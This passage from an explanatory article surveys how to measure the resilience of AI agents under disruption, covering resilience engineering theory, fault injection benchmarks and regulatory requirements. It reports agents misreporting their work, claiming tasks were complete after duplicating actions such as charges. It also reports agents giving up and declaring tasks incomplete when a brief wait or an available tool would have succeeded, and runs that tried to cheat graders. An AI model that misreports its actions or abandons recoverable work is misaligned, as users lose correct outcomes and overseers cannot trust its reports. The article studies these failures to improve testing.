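Woods proposes measuring saturation, which is how much of a system's capacity to respond is already used up. A system close to saturation may perform well but be unable to respond to the next event. If disturbances keep coming, its responses fall behind and it can suddenly collapse, which Woods calls decompensation. Testers can look for this by introducing a second change before the agent has recovered from the first. For example, if the rail operator changed its fare rules again at task 25, the fast learner would be at 60% instead of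 90% when the change came, and its original curve does not show how much further its score would fall.

### Hollnagel's four abilities

*How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) divides resilience into four abilities. Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid has a set of questions about each. The last column below lists places where a tester might look for the same ability in an agent.

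| Ability | Questions in the grid | Possible evidence from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Which events is the organisation ready for? How fast can it respond, and for how long? | Success after the change |
| Monitor | Which indicators does it watch, and how does it know they are valid? | Detection delay, and what the agent chose to check |
| Learn | Does it study successes as well as failures? Does it do so all the time or only after an event? | Whether it handles a second, similar change better |
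| Anticipate | How far ahead does it look, and how does it justify spending on the future? | What it does to prepare before the change |

A success curve mostly measures an agent's ability to respond. It cannot show anticipation in a trial like SAIL-ON's, because the evaluators introduce the novelty without warning. To measure anticipation, a tester could include a warning. For example, the rail operator might announce its new system 20 tasks in advance, and the tester could record whether the agent reads the announcement and asks for the new login details.

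To fill in the grid, people who know the organisation's daily work rate each ability on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing". They rate how the organisation typically works, not how it performed in its latest accidents. Hollnagel rejects a single score because he sees resilience as something an organisation does rather than something it has. For the same reason, *RAG*, the epilogue to *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, rules out measuring resilience by counting accidents. The ratings form a profile of the four abilities, and the right balance between them depends on the organisation. For a fire brigade, responding well matters more than thinking about the distant future, while a sales organisation may need both equally.

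The grid has clear limits as a measure. The ratings are insiders' judgments, and *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, requires users to rewrite the questions for each organisation. Two companies that both rate themselves "satisfactory" may therefore mean different things. The grid is probably more useful for the company that deploys an agent than for the agent itself, since the company has to ask who would notice failing bookings and what they would do next.

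Hollnagel also argues that a resilient organisation must be safe, because the same thing cannot go right and wrong at once. This argument doesn't apply to an agent's success rate, because a booking made through a manager's account without permission counts as a success even though something also went wrong.

### The resilience triangle

Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed the best-known numerical measure of resilience in 2003, for communities hit by earthquakes. They plotted the quality of a service, from 0% to 100%, over time. The earthquake makes the line drop at once, and repairs gradually bring it back up. The gap between the line and full service is roughly a triangle, which the Structural Engineers Association of California describes as an idealised picture of the loss of function.

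The area of the gap measures the total loss. If Q₀ is the reference level and Q(t) is the level at time t, then

loss = ∫ (Q₀ − Q(t)) dt

over the period from the disturbance to full recovery. With a sudden drop of D and a steady recovery over a time T, the loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × D × T. Halving the drop therefore reduces the loss as much as halving the recovery time.

For the railway agents, the number of tasks replaces time, and each agent's success rate before the change can serve as Q₀. The fast learner's shortfall shrinks from 50 points to 10 over the first 50 tasks and stays at 10 for the next 50. The steady agent's shortfall is always 10 points.

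| | Fast learner | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | (50 + 10)/2 × 50 + 10 × 50 | 10 × 100 |
| Loss in percentage-point-tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra failed bookings | 20 | 10 |
| Share of performance without the change | 2,000 / 9,000 = 22% | 1,000 / 7,000 = 14% |
| Bookings completed | 70 | 60 |

The steady agent looks more resilient by this measure, yet the fast learner completes ten more bookings. The fast learner loses more partly because it performed better before the change. If the tester follows the earthquake researchers and measures from 100%, the area includes all failures. It is then 3,000 for the fast learner and 4,000 for the steady agent, which reverses the ranking. Measuring from an agent's own earlier level isolates the effect of the change, while measuring from 100% also includes the agent's competence.

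The result also depends on the length of the trial. Half of the fast learner's loss is the temporary triangle, ½ × 40 × 50 = 1,000. The other half comes from the 10 points it never regains, and this part grows as the trial continues. As a share of earlier performance, the fast learner's loss falls toward 11% in longer trials, while the steady agent's stays at 14%, and the two are equal after 350 tasks. Reporting the temporary and permanent losses separately would make the result depend less on when the tester stops the trial.

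The area also weights every failure equally, regardless of how much harm it does. The fast learner has a lower success rate than the steady agent until about task 25 and a higher one afterward. In the first 25 tasks, the fast learner fails 12.5 times on average and the steady agent fails 10 times. In the remaining 75, the fast learner fails 17.5 times and the steady agent fails 30 times. The two agents would do equal harm overall if each early failure were five times as harmful as a later one. If early failures were even more harmful, the company should choose the steady agent. They might be that harmful if the change came just before a trade fair that half the staff had to attend. They might be less harmful than later ones if employees checked every booking during the first weeks.

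Harm can also depend on how many failures arrive at once. Suppose the company's clerks can repair four failed bookings for every ten tasks, which is enough to repair all of the steady agent's failures. The fast learner's failures exceed that capacity until task 25, leaving about 2.5 bookings unrepaired. But from task 50 onward, the fast learner needs only half of the clerks' capacity, while the steady agent still uses all of it. In Woods's terms, the steady agent keeps the clerks saturated, leaving them no capacity to handle a second disturbance.

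### Performance as the disturbance grows

The triangle follows one disturbance over time. To study graceful degradation, a tester makes the disturbance progressively worse and plots performance against its severity. Degradation is graceful if performance falls gradually and the system ends up in a safe state instead of collapsing.

Imagine two more railway agents, which a tester runs with up to four of the booking system's functions disabled:

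| Functions disabled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual agent | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Cliff agent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The two agents have the same average score, but the gradual agent loses 10 points for each function lost, while the cliff agent loses nothing at first and then collapses. A company that rarely loses more than two functions should prefer the cliff agent. A tester who stopped at two functions would have called that agent perfectly robust, so the test has to continue until performance breaks down.

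The success rate also leaves out what happens in the failed runs. With four functions disabled, the gradual agent would score 50% whether it left the other half of the bookings in a queue for a clerk or bought tickets for the wrong dates.

### Agents that lose their tools

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, ran a test of this kind on 327 retail tasks, such as tracing the payment method behind a delivery. The agent can use 1,665 tools but has to find them by searching, and each task needs at least five tool calls. The researchers disabled some of the tools that lead to the answer but always left at least one route to it open. They raised the severity by blocking 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the routes, and finally all but one.

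All four models in this comparison did worse as more routes closed. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with every route open and about 30% with one route left. When the only route left was the longest one, it solved 11.4%.

Some of that last drop, from 30% to 11%, probably reflects the length of the remaining route, because tasks that needed more steps were harder even without any blocking. Unblocked tasks of the same length would be a better comparison. The share of closed routes is also a rough measure of severity, because an agent that would have taken an open route anyway may not notice the disturbance.

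Accuracy also depended on how a tool failed. In place of a disabled tool, the agent found one that returned an error message, silently returned a wrong value (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), or did a related but different job. Silent wrong values lowered accuracy the most. The models used them in a later tool call in 42% of cases but never used an error message that way. Tools that did a different job caused little trouble because the models seldom called them. Counting only the lost tools would miss these differences.

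When an agent was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than 5 percentage points, so lack of time was not the main problem.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how failed runs ended, which a plain degradation curve does not show:

| Model | Solved, nothing blocked | Most common ending of failed runs | Share, nothing blocked | Share, with blocking |
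|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.2% | Searches without result | 90.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | Says it cannot find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |

DeepSeek solved more tasks than GPT-5.4 but also gave more wrong answers. Judging by the shares in the table, with nothing blocked, DeepSeek gave wrong values on roughly 22% of all tasks and GPT-5.4 on at most about 11%. An accounts department might well prefer GPT-5.4, since a wrong account number can do more damage than a missing one. Its missing answers still count as failures to recover, because every task had a solution and GPT-5.4 was told this in its instructions.

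Blocking mostly changed how often a model failed, while its typical way of failing stayed the same. If this holds for other models, testers could use mild disturbances to learn how an agent tends to fail before risking severe ones. The models tested are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may fail differently.

The results also show why saturation is hard to measure. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash solved almost the same share of unblocked tasks, but GPT-5.4 used an average of 23 of the 100 allowed turns, while Gemini used 58. GPT-5.4 seems to have had more capacity in reserve, but these averages include failed runs. Much of Gemini's turn use probably came from long, fruitless searches, and GPT-5.4 tended to give up with most of its turns unused. Comparing only successful runs would give a better idea of how much reserve each model had.

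### Decline over longer tasks

The Graceful Degradation Score in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completes. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the supplied tests 0.20. An agent that did everything except preserve the data would score 0.80. The score gives credit for partial work, which is useful on long tasks, but despite its name, it does not show whether the agent stopped in a safe state.

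The study varies the length of the task and doesn't introduce a growing disturbance either. Its 396 tasks would take a person anything from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses. With the simpler harness, average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

The decline varied greatly by type of work. The Graceful Degradation Score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of similar length. Human working time is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a task is for an agent.

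The study summarises each model's decline as a slope, which it defines first using the Graceful Degradation Score and later using the success rate. The slopes reported for the main study lie between −0.002 and 0, which fit neither definition. The last column below shows slopes recalculated from the published success rates, as the change in percentage points from one length group to the next along a fitted line.

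| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | −4.7 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | −9.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% | −5.9 |

The slope alone would be a bad basis for choosing a model. Llama 3.1 8B has a flatter slope than GLM-4.5 Air, but only because its score started so low that it could not fall much further. Almost all of Mistral Nemo's decline comes between the first two groups, which its slope does not show. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest, a drop that testing only short tasks would not have revealed.

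Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent's behaviour breaks down, which they call meltdown. Their detector uses entropy to measure how varied the agent's last five tool calls are and raises a flag above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. Repeated calls to the same tool have zero entropy, so the detector misses the looping that the paper gives as a typical sign of meltdown.

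The detector flagged DeepSeek V3 most often, in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. The researchers attribute this to stronger models trying more ambitious strategies. The result might equally mean that these models use a wider range of tools when they are working well.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, also treats resilience as more than keeping performance up. It describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or changes, or can keep functioning through them and degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. It also asks organisations to show that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. To show this, an organisation needs evidence of how failed runs end as well as a success curve.

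Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both in the system and in its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no minimum score for recovery or degradation, so providers have to choose and justify their own tests.

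The original Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current law for the dates that apply to them.

### Planned disturbances and real surprises

Resilience engineers object that planned disturbances cannot measure how well a system copes with surprise. They see resilience as a capacity that a system has before a disturbance and may never have needed. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, gives the example of space shuttle mission controllers, who became skilled at handling anomalies while expecting the next one to be unlike any they had practised.

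Woods also argues that optimising a system can make the problem worse. He cites the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who described systems that are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations". He writes that as such systems grow and become more interconnected, their average performance improves but a larger share of their failures are major collapses. Training an agent on a published list of tool failures might therefore raise its score but make it more fragile to other failures.

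According to Woods, people usually prevent these collapses by improvising, so smoothly that others do not notice. This is a reason to test an agent together with the staff who will work with it. A trial of the railway agent alone would leave out the clerks, whose improvising may keep a bad week of bookings from becoming a crisis.

Testers can reply that a planned disturbance may still surprise the agent and its developers. SAIL-ON kept its novelties secret to preserve this surprise. Woods himself praises internet companies that "embrace" small failures, even during important periods, because these build general skills for handling later ones. If small failures can build such skills, testers should be able to use controlled failures to check whether an agent has them.

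Standard tests also allow comparisons, which case studies do not. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) supports standard measures of disaster resilience partly because they would let communities compare themselves with one another and track their progress. A company choosing between two agents similarly needs to compare how well they cope before a disaster happens.

The objection applies most to good scores. An agent that collapses under a disturbance its testers foresaw is unlikely to be reliable under one they didn't, but an agent that copes may only have met familiar problems. Testers can check for familiarity by hiding some kinds of disturbance from developers and reporting those results separately. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs with known kinds of fault and 50% with equally severe hidden ones, the 50% is the better guide to how it will handle surprises,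 though it still covers only surprises the testers could imagine.

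## Injecting faults into working agents

Liu and colleagues disabled tools in their retail tasks and measured how far each model's average score fell. An average doesn't show whether a particular run failed because of the disabled tool or would have failed anyway. To find out, a tester can run the same task twice, once normally and once with a single deliberate fault. Engineers call this fault injection, and companies such as Netflix use it on their own live services.

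### The procedure

The railway company could test its booking agent like this:

1. Pick a task the agent can usually do, such as buying one ticket, and write down what the rail operator's records should show afterwards: one ticket and one charge.
2. Run the task without a fault and check the records.
3. Restore the starting state and run the task again with the same model, tools, instructions, limits and random seed, but with one fault at a chosen call.
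4. Check the agent's final answer, the operator's records and a log of every action that took effect.
5. Repeat this for many tasks and compare the runs pair by pair.

The tester has to check records kept outside the agent because the agent may not know what it has done. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had carried out an action twice. Checking the log as well as the final balance is useful because an agent might charge a customer twice and then refund one payment. The balance would be right, but the customer would have paid twice for a while.

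The injection software can itself disturb an agent. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, checked for this by also running each task with the software installed but set to pass every message through unchanged. These runs did not differ significantly from runs without the software.

Random variation between runs is hard to remove because commercial models can give different answers even with the same seed. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will fail about one in ten runs with an injected fault, even if the fault is harmless. Running each task twice without a fault would show how many failures to expect from chance alone.

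### Choosing the fault

A tester has four main choices to make about a fault:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Explicit: the booking system returns an error | Silent: it returns an outdated fare as if it were current |
| Duration | Temporary: the next attempt works | Permanent: the fault lasts for the whole run |
| Timing | Before the action: the order never reaches the operator | After the action: the operator issues the ticket, but the confirmation gets lost |
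| Route to success | Open: another booking tool still works | Closed: the operator has suspended the agent's account |

The right response depends on the combination. If the order never arrived, the agent should resend it, but if the ticket exists, resending it is a mistake. If every route is closed, the agent should stop and tell someone.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, point out that random faults make these cases hard to tell apart. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault clears on the next call, while one that chooses sensibly can still fail if the fault persists. They therefore assign some tasks to one of three scenarios, in which the agent should retry, switch to another tool or give up.

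To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected problem reports from 1,774 public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. In the mix, 71% of the faults were explicit errors and 91% were permanent. Because problem reports over-represent persistent failures, the researchers treat the mix as a stress test. Injecting these faults lowered their agents' average quality score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

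### A payment without a confirmation

Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a fault engineers call a lost acknowledgment. The agent sees only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the service. Repeating the request may charge the customer twice, and giving up may let the subscription lapse.

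Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, built their main study around this fault. It covers 12 tasks in areas such as payments, databases and messaging, with 2,880 pairs of clean and faulted runs. For each pair, let C be 1 if the clean run succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let F be the same for the faulted run. Then

conditional recovery rate = sum of (C × F) ÷ sum of C

The clean run succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 pairs (83.5%). The faulted run also succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406, so the conditional recovery rate is 46.7%. This rate excludes the 474 pairs in which the agent failed even without a fault. Including them in the denominator would lower it to 39.0%.

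The rate can mislead when two agents differ in competence. Suppose the fast-learning railway agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in clean runs and recovers from faults in 45 of those tasks, while the steady agent completes 70 and recovers in 42. The steady agent has the higher rate, 60% against 50%, but completes fewer faulted tasks. Its rate may also be higher only because faults are easier to recover from in the tasks it can do. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing the agents on the tasks that both complete in clean runs.

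Sah and colleagues compared three recovery policies:

| Policy | Conditional recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry: repeat a failed call up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Journal of actions kept on the agent's side | 43.9% | 51.7% |

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the server recognise a repeat and ignore it. The keys helped only moderately because the server honoured them in only three of the 12 tasks, where recovery was 100%. Three other tasks were safe for different reasons, such as a database that rejected duplicate changes. The remaining six had no protection. The journal couldn't help much either, because it recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the server had acted on it.

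Sah and colleagues ran the main study on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), then repeated it with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Under naive retry, Gemini completed 81% of its clean runs and GLM completed 77%, but their conditional recovery rates were only 21% and 22%, and they duplicated an action in 66% and 51% of trials. The small Llama models had recovered twice as often under the same policy, so greater capability evidently did not help. The policy repeats a call after any error, which probably leaves a model little chance to use better judgment.

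When the researchers made every server honour idempotency keys, the same two commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and duplicated nothing.

The timing of the fault made a large difference too. On four tasks that allowed a comparison, the commercial models had these conditional recovery rates:

| Policy | Fault before the action | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
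| Check the outside state, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first is unnecessary if nothing has happened yet, and it helps a great deal if the action is complete. A half-finished action is harder because the agent has to both notice and repair it. The check-first policy succeeded only on a cloud deployment, where a public catalogue showed that the new service was already running. In a code-repository task, a leftover lock file made the next attempt fail. With only four tasks, a different selection could produce quite different averages.

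### How far scores fall across models

Chen and colleagues at Amazon added faults to existing tests of customer service and tool use. They ran seven models on ten groups of tasks. Each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task. The nine types of fault included timeouts, expired logins and outdated data. The success rate fell in 69 of the 70 pairings of model and task group. The largest drop was 46.7 points, from 71.9% to 25.2%, for the small model Qwen3-4B on a set of retail tasks. The one rise, of 6 points, was on a group of only 50 airline tasks, where the researchers estimated the noise at about 5 to 7 points.

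Faults could also change the ranking. On one group of retail tasks, GLM-4.7 scored 60.5% without faults and Qwen3-235B scored 57.9%. With faults, GLM-4.7 fell to 29.8% and Qwen3-235B to 42.1%. The 40% fault rate is deliberately severe, so a company choosing between the two models would need to know how often its own tools fail. These results leave out the scenario in which the agent should give up, because the original tests award no points for stopping.

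Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, designed a test called ToolMaze to separate explicit from silent faults and temporary from permanent ones. It has 400 tasks, each run once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations, for 2,000 runs in all. The researchers tested nine models, and then tested them again with a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover. These are the shares of tasks that two of the models completed:

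| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| With warning | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| With warning | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

Silent faults did the most damage because the models accepted the tools' output as correct. The warning helped greatly, so part of the problem was that the models weren't checking for errors. Without a warning, a score comes closer to measuring whether an agent detects faults on its own.

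ToolMaze's recovery rate differs from the conditional one in UndoBench. It is the share of runs encountering the fault in which the agent retried, switched or stopped appropriately, even if it later failed the task for another reason. With the warning, the average rate was 81% for explicit temporary faults and 38% for explicit permanent ones. For silent faults it was about 28% and 18%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models were much better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovering. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in clean success and 4.9 points in recovery. Iannillo and colleagues similarly found that a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its clean score than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family. These comparisons cover few models, and size is only one way newer models differ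 from older ones.

### Testing recovery in a real application

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) used a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agent had to read files about an incident, check the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The instructions supplied the wording of the issue and the report, so the test measured whether the agent carried out the steps, not whether it could compose the text.

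Gupta scored the final state of GitLab separately from whether the agent followed the procedure. In 318 of the 1,879 runs with a known outcome, the issue and report were correct but the agent had not met the other requirements, usually because it had skipped files it was supposed to read. In one set of 32 runs without faults, GPT-4.1 produced the correct state every time but met all the requirements only 17 times. Without separate scores, a tester could easily think an agent had recovered poorly when it had actually failed to follow the procedure.

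The main comparison, of 1,944 planned runs, tested whether advice helps. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn. Compared with the reminder, advice changed the success rate by −8.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.0 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.1 for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some outcomes are missing.

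In 20 matched cases, GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral reminder. All 20 involved a rate limit, a temporary block for making too many requests, that would have cleared within five seconds. After reading the advice, the agents called no more tools and reported that they could not finish. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have prompted them to stop, although Gupta could not isolate the cause.

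In later experiments with a revised policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, even without advice, so the tasks are too easy to compare how well current models recover. But a strong model can evidently still follow bad advice. In another experiment, the original advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success by 7.9 points, and all of the losses came during bursts of server errors.

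### How an error message reaches the model

An agent's score also depends on where in the conversation the model reads about a failure. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They varied how they delivered guidance, such as a sentence explaining that retrying would not help, while keeping its content the same.

The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B's response to an error it could not fix, when it was supposed to stop and tell the user. With the error left in the tool's reply and no guidance, it stopped in 95% of cases. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and added a guidance note to the user's original request, it stopped in 2%. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost the same difference between the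 last two setups, but the other models gained little from keeping the failed call.

Woo and colleagues then built the last form into the software that runs the models. Without changing the models, this raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate on explicit temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. There was no measurable gain on a different set of 24 tasks. The software also has to infer the kind of error from its text, and it gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors.

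The wording of the error message can matter just as much. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models that could act only through the tools supplied. These are the average recovery rates for two kinds of failure:

| Message after the failed call | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
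| The cause only | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and a step written for developers | 45% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

The step for developers was a terminal command in the first case and "Wait before retrying" in the second. The models had neither a terminal nor a clock, so most gave up. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models tested, dropped from 75% to 6% when the message included the terminal command, even though it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

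The rate-limit results partly reflect the test's design, in which an immediate retry always worked. In ordinary use, an agent that stops when told to wait may be acting sensibly. The models probably scored well with the vague message because it gave them no reason not to try again.

### Which part of the system recovered

In UndoBench, the two commercial models recovered in 21% of cases with naive retry, 33% with idempotency keys that only some servers honoured, and 97% when every server honoured them. A recovery rate therefore describes the whole system, including the model, retry policy, harness and server.

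Li tried to separate these influences by varying the model, harness and server rules across 25,930 simulated runs while keeping the tasks the same. When the acknowledgment of an action was lost, the strongest models almost always checked whether the action had happened. They duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. For faults that such a check can resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation that Li's statistical model could explain.

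The strongest models did much worse when the original request was only delayed. In 56% of runs, they checked for the request, found nothing, and sent it again before the original arrived. For faults like this, the server's rules accounted for 81% of the explained variation and the model for 8%.

Li also proves that better reasoning cannot solve the problem. Suppose a request never arrived. An agent that always finishes its task must send it again within some time, T. Now suppose the request is delayed and its effect becomes visible only after T. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request had never arrived, so the agent still sends a second request. Both requests take effect. Checking is enough only if the service guarantees a maximum delay and the agent waits that long. With an idempotency key, the server recognises the two requests as one, however late the first one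 arrives.

Retry policies can cause harm before the model is involved, because some client software repeats failed calls without telling the model. When Li turned on this feature, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

The evidence on harnesses is mixed. Li found that three commercial harnesses and a minimal one had similar rates of duplicate actions, from 26% to 30%. The two agent frameworks in UndoBench also gave nearly identical results. But Iannillo and colleagues found that frameworks differed in how well they tolerated faults, and suggest that the framework matters more than the size of the model. They measured the quality of the finished work after mostly permanent errors, where the way a framework plans and handles exceptions may matter more. Li also gave the harnesses the same instructions and restricted their tools, which would have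 made them more alike.

A tester should publish the model version, harness, retry settings and server guarantees with the score. The tester should change only one of these at a time to find out which causes a weakness.

### How these tests go wrong

**Unsolvable faults.** If no response could complete a task, failing it doesn't measure the agent's ability to recover. AgentFaultBench includes such cases in its main score, such as one in which the agent loses its permissions partway through, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%. Silent faults can also be unsolvable if the wrong value is plausible and the agent has no second source to compare it with. Testers can check whether a task is still solvable by running a reference program that is given information about the fault. Li's reference program reached only 87%, which makes the agents' 72% look considerably better. Cases in which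 the agent should stop need a separate score.

In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues set up to inject a fault, no fault took effect, sometimes because the agent gave a plausible answer without using any tools. Excluding these runs increased the average drop in the score from 60% to 67%.

Instructions can reveal the problem being tested. Li's tasks ended with a request to do everything exactly once, which users seldom add. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

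**Too few repeats or tasks.** As Khanal and colleagues note, a company may run an agent thousands of times, so consistent success matters more than a single good attempt. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026, a different Gupta from the one who wrote AgentFaultBench) measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, and how that chance changes with the wording of the request and the rate of faults. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row but only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

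The experiment used only 20 tasks, with two attempts at each, and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and one that reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). That 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, even if every fault is treated as independent, so the simple design may have no real advantage.

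More repeats can't make up for a lack of variety in the tasks. UndoBench ran each task with 20 seeds, but because it had only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash's 21% recovery rate runs from 3% to 44%.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on retail tasks with injected faults. Its success rate on new retail tasks with faults rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, but it gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a separate test of tool use. All of these tests used the same nine types of fault, so none of the gains show that the model would cope with an unfamiliar type.

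## Checking that the score measures more than competence

A capable agent will usually outperform a weaker one after a change because it was already better before the change. A high score in a novelty trial might therefore reflect only competence. To test whether adaptivity is separate, testers have to run the same agents with and without the change and check whether agents that score similarly without it score differently with it.

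*When Successful Strategies Fail*, the September 2026 study of command-line agents by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, most directly checks whether the score measures more than competence. It introduces AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), software that pairs an existing task with a version that has a hidden change.

### Breaking an assumption

Agents can complete a command-line task in many ways, so an arbitrary change may leave an agent's method untouched or make the task impossible. AGNI avoids both by starting from runs that succeeded. The model GPT-5.5 does the work at each step:

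1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads these runs and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable folder or an installed tool.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do or how the system responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution, leaving the instructions and the success criteria alone.
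5. AGNI checks that the old reference solution now fails and the new one passes.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps the pair only if at least one attempt passes, every passing attempt adapted to the change, and none tried to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent must count the log lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so the usual search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini checked the zero counts by inspecting the raw bytes, then decoded the files and got the counts right. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 repeated the search and concluded that the words did not occur.

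The assumptions come from GPT-5.5's runs, so other models might have worked differently and never encountered the change. But at least 90% of each model's runs touched the changed component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

### Seven models before and after

The researchers tested seven models on 140 pairs from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted each task five times in the same harness. The table gives success rates on the original and changed tasks.

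| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
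| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average gap | 30.7 points | 26.0 points | 16.5 points |

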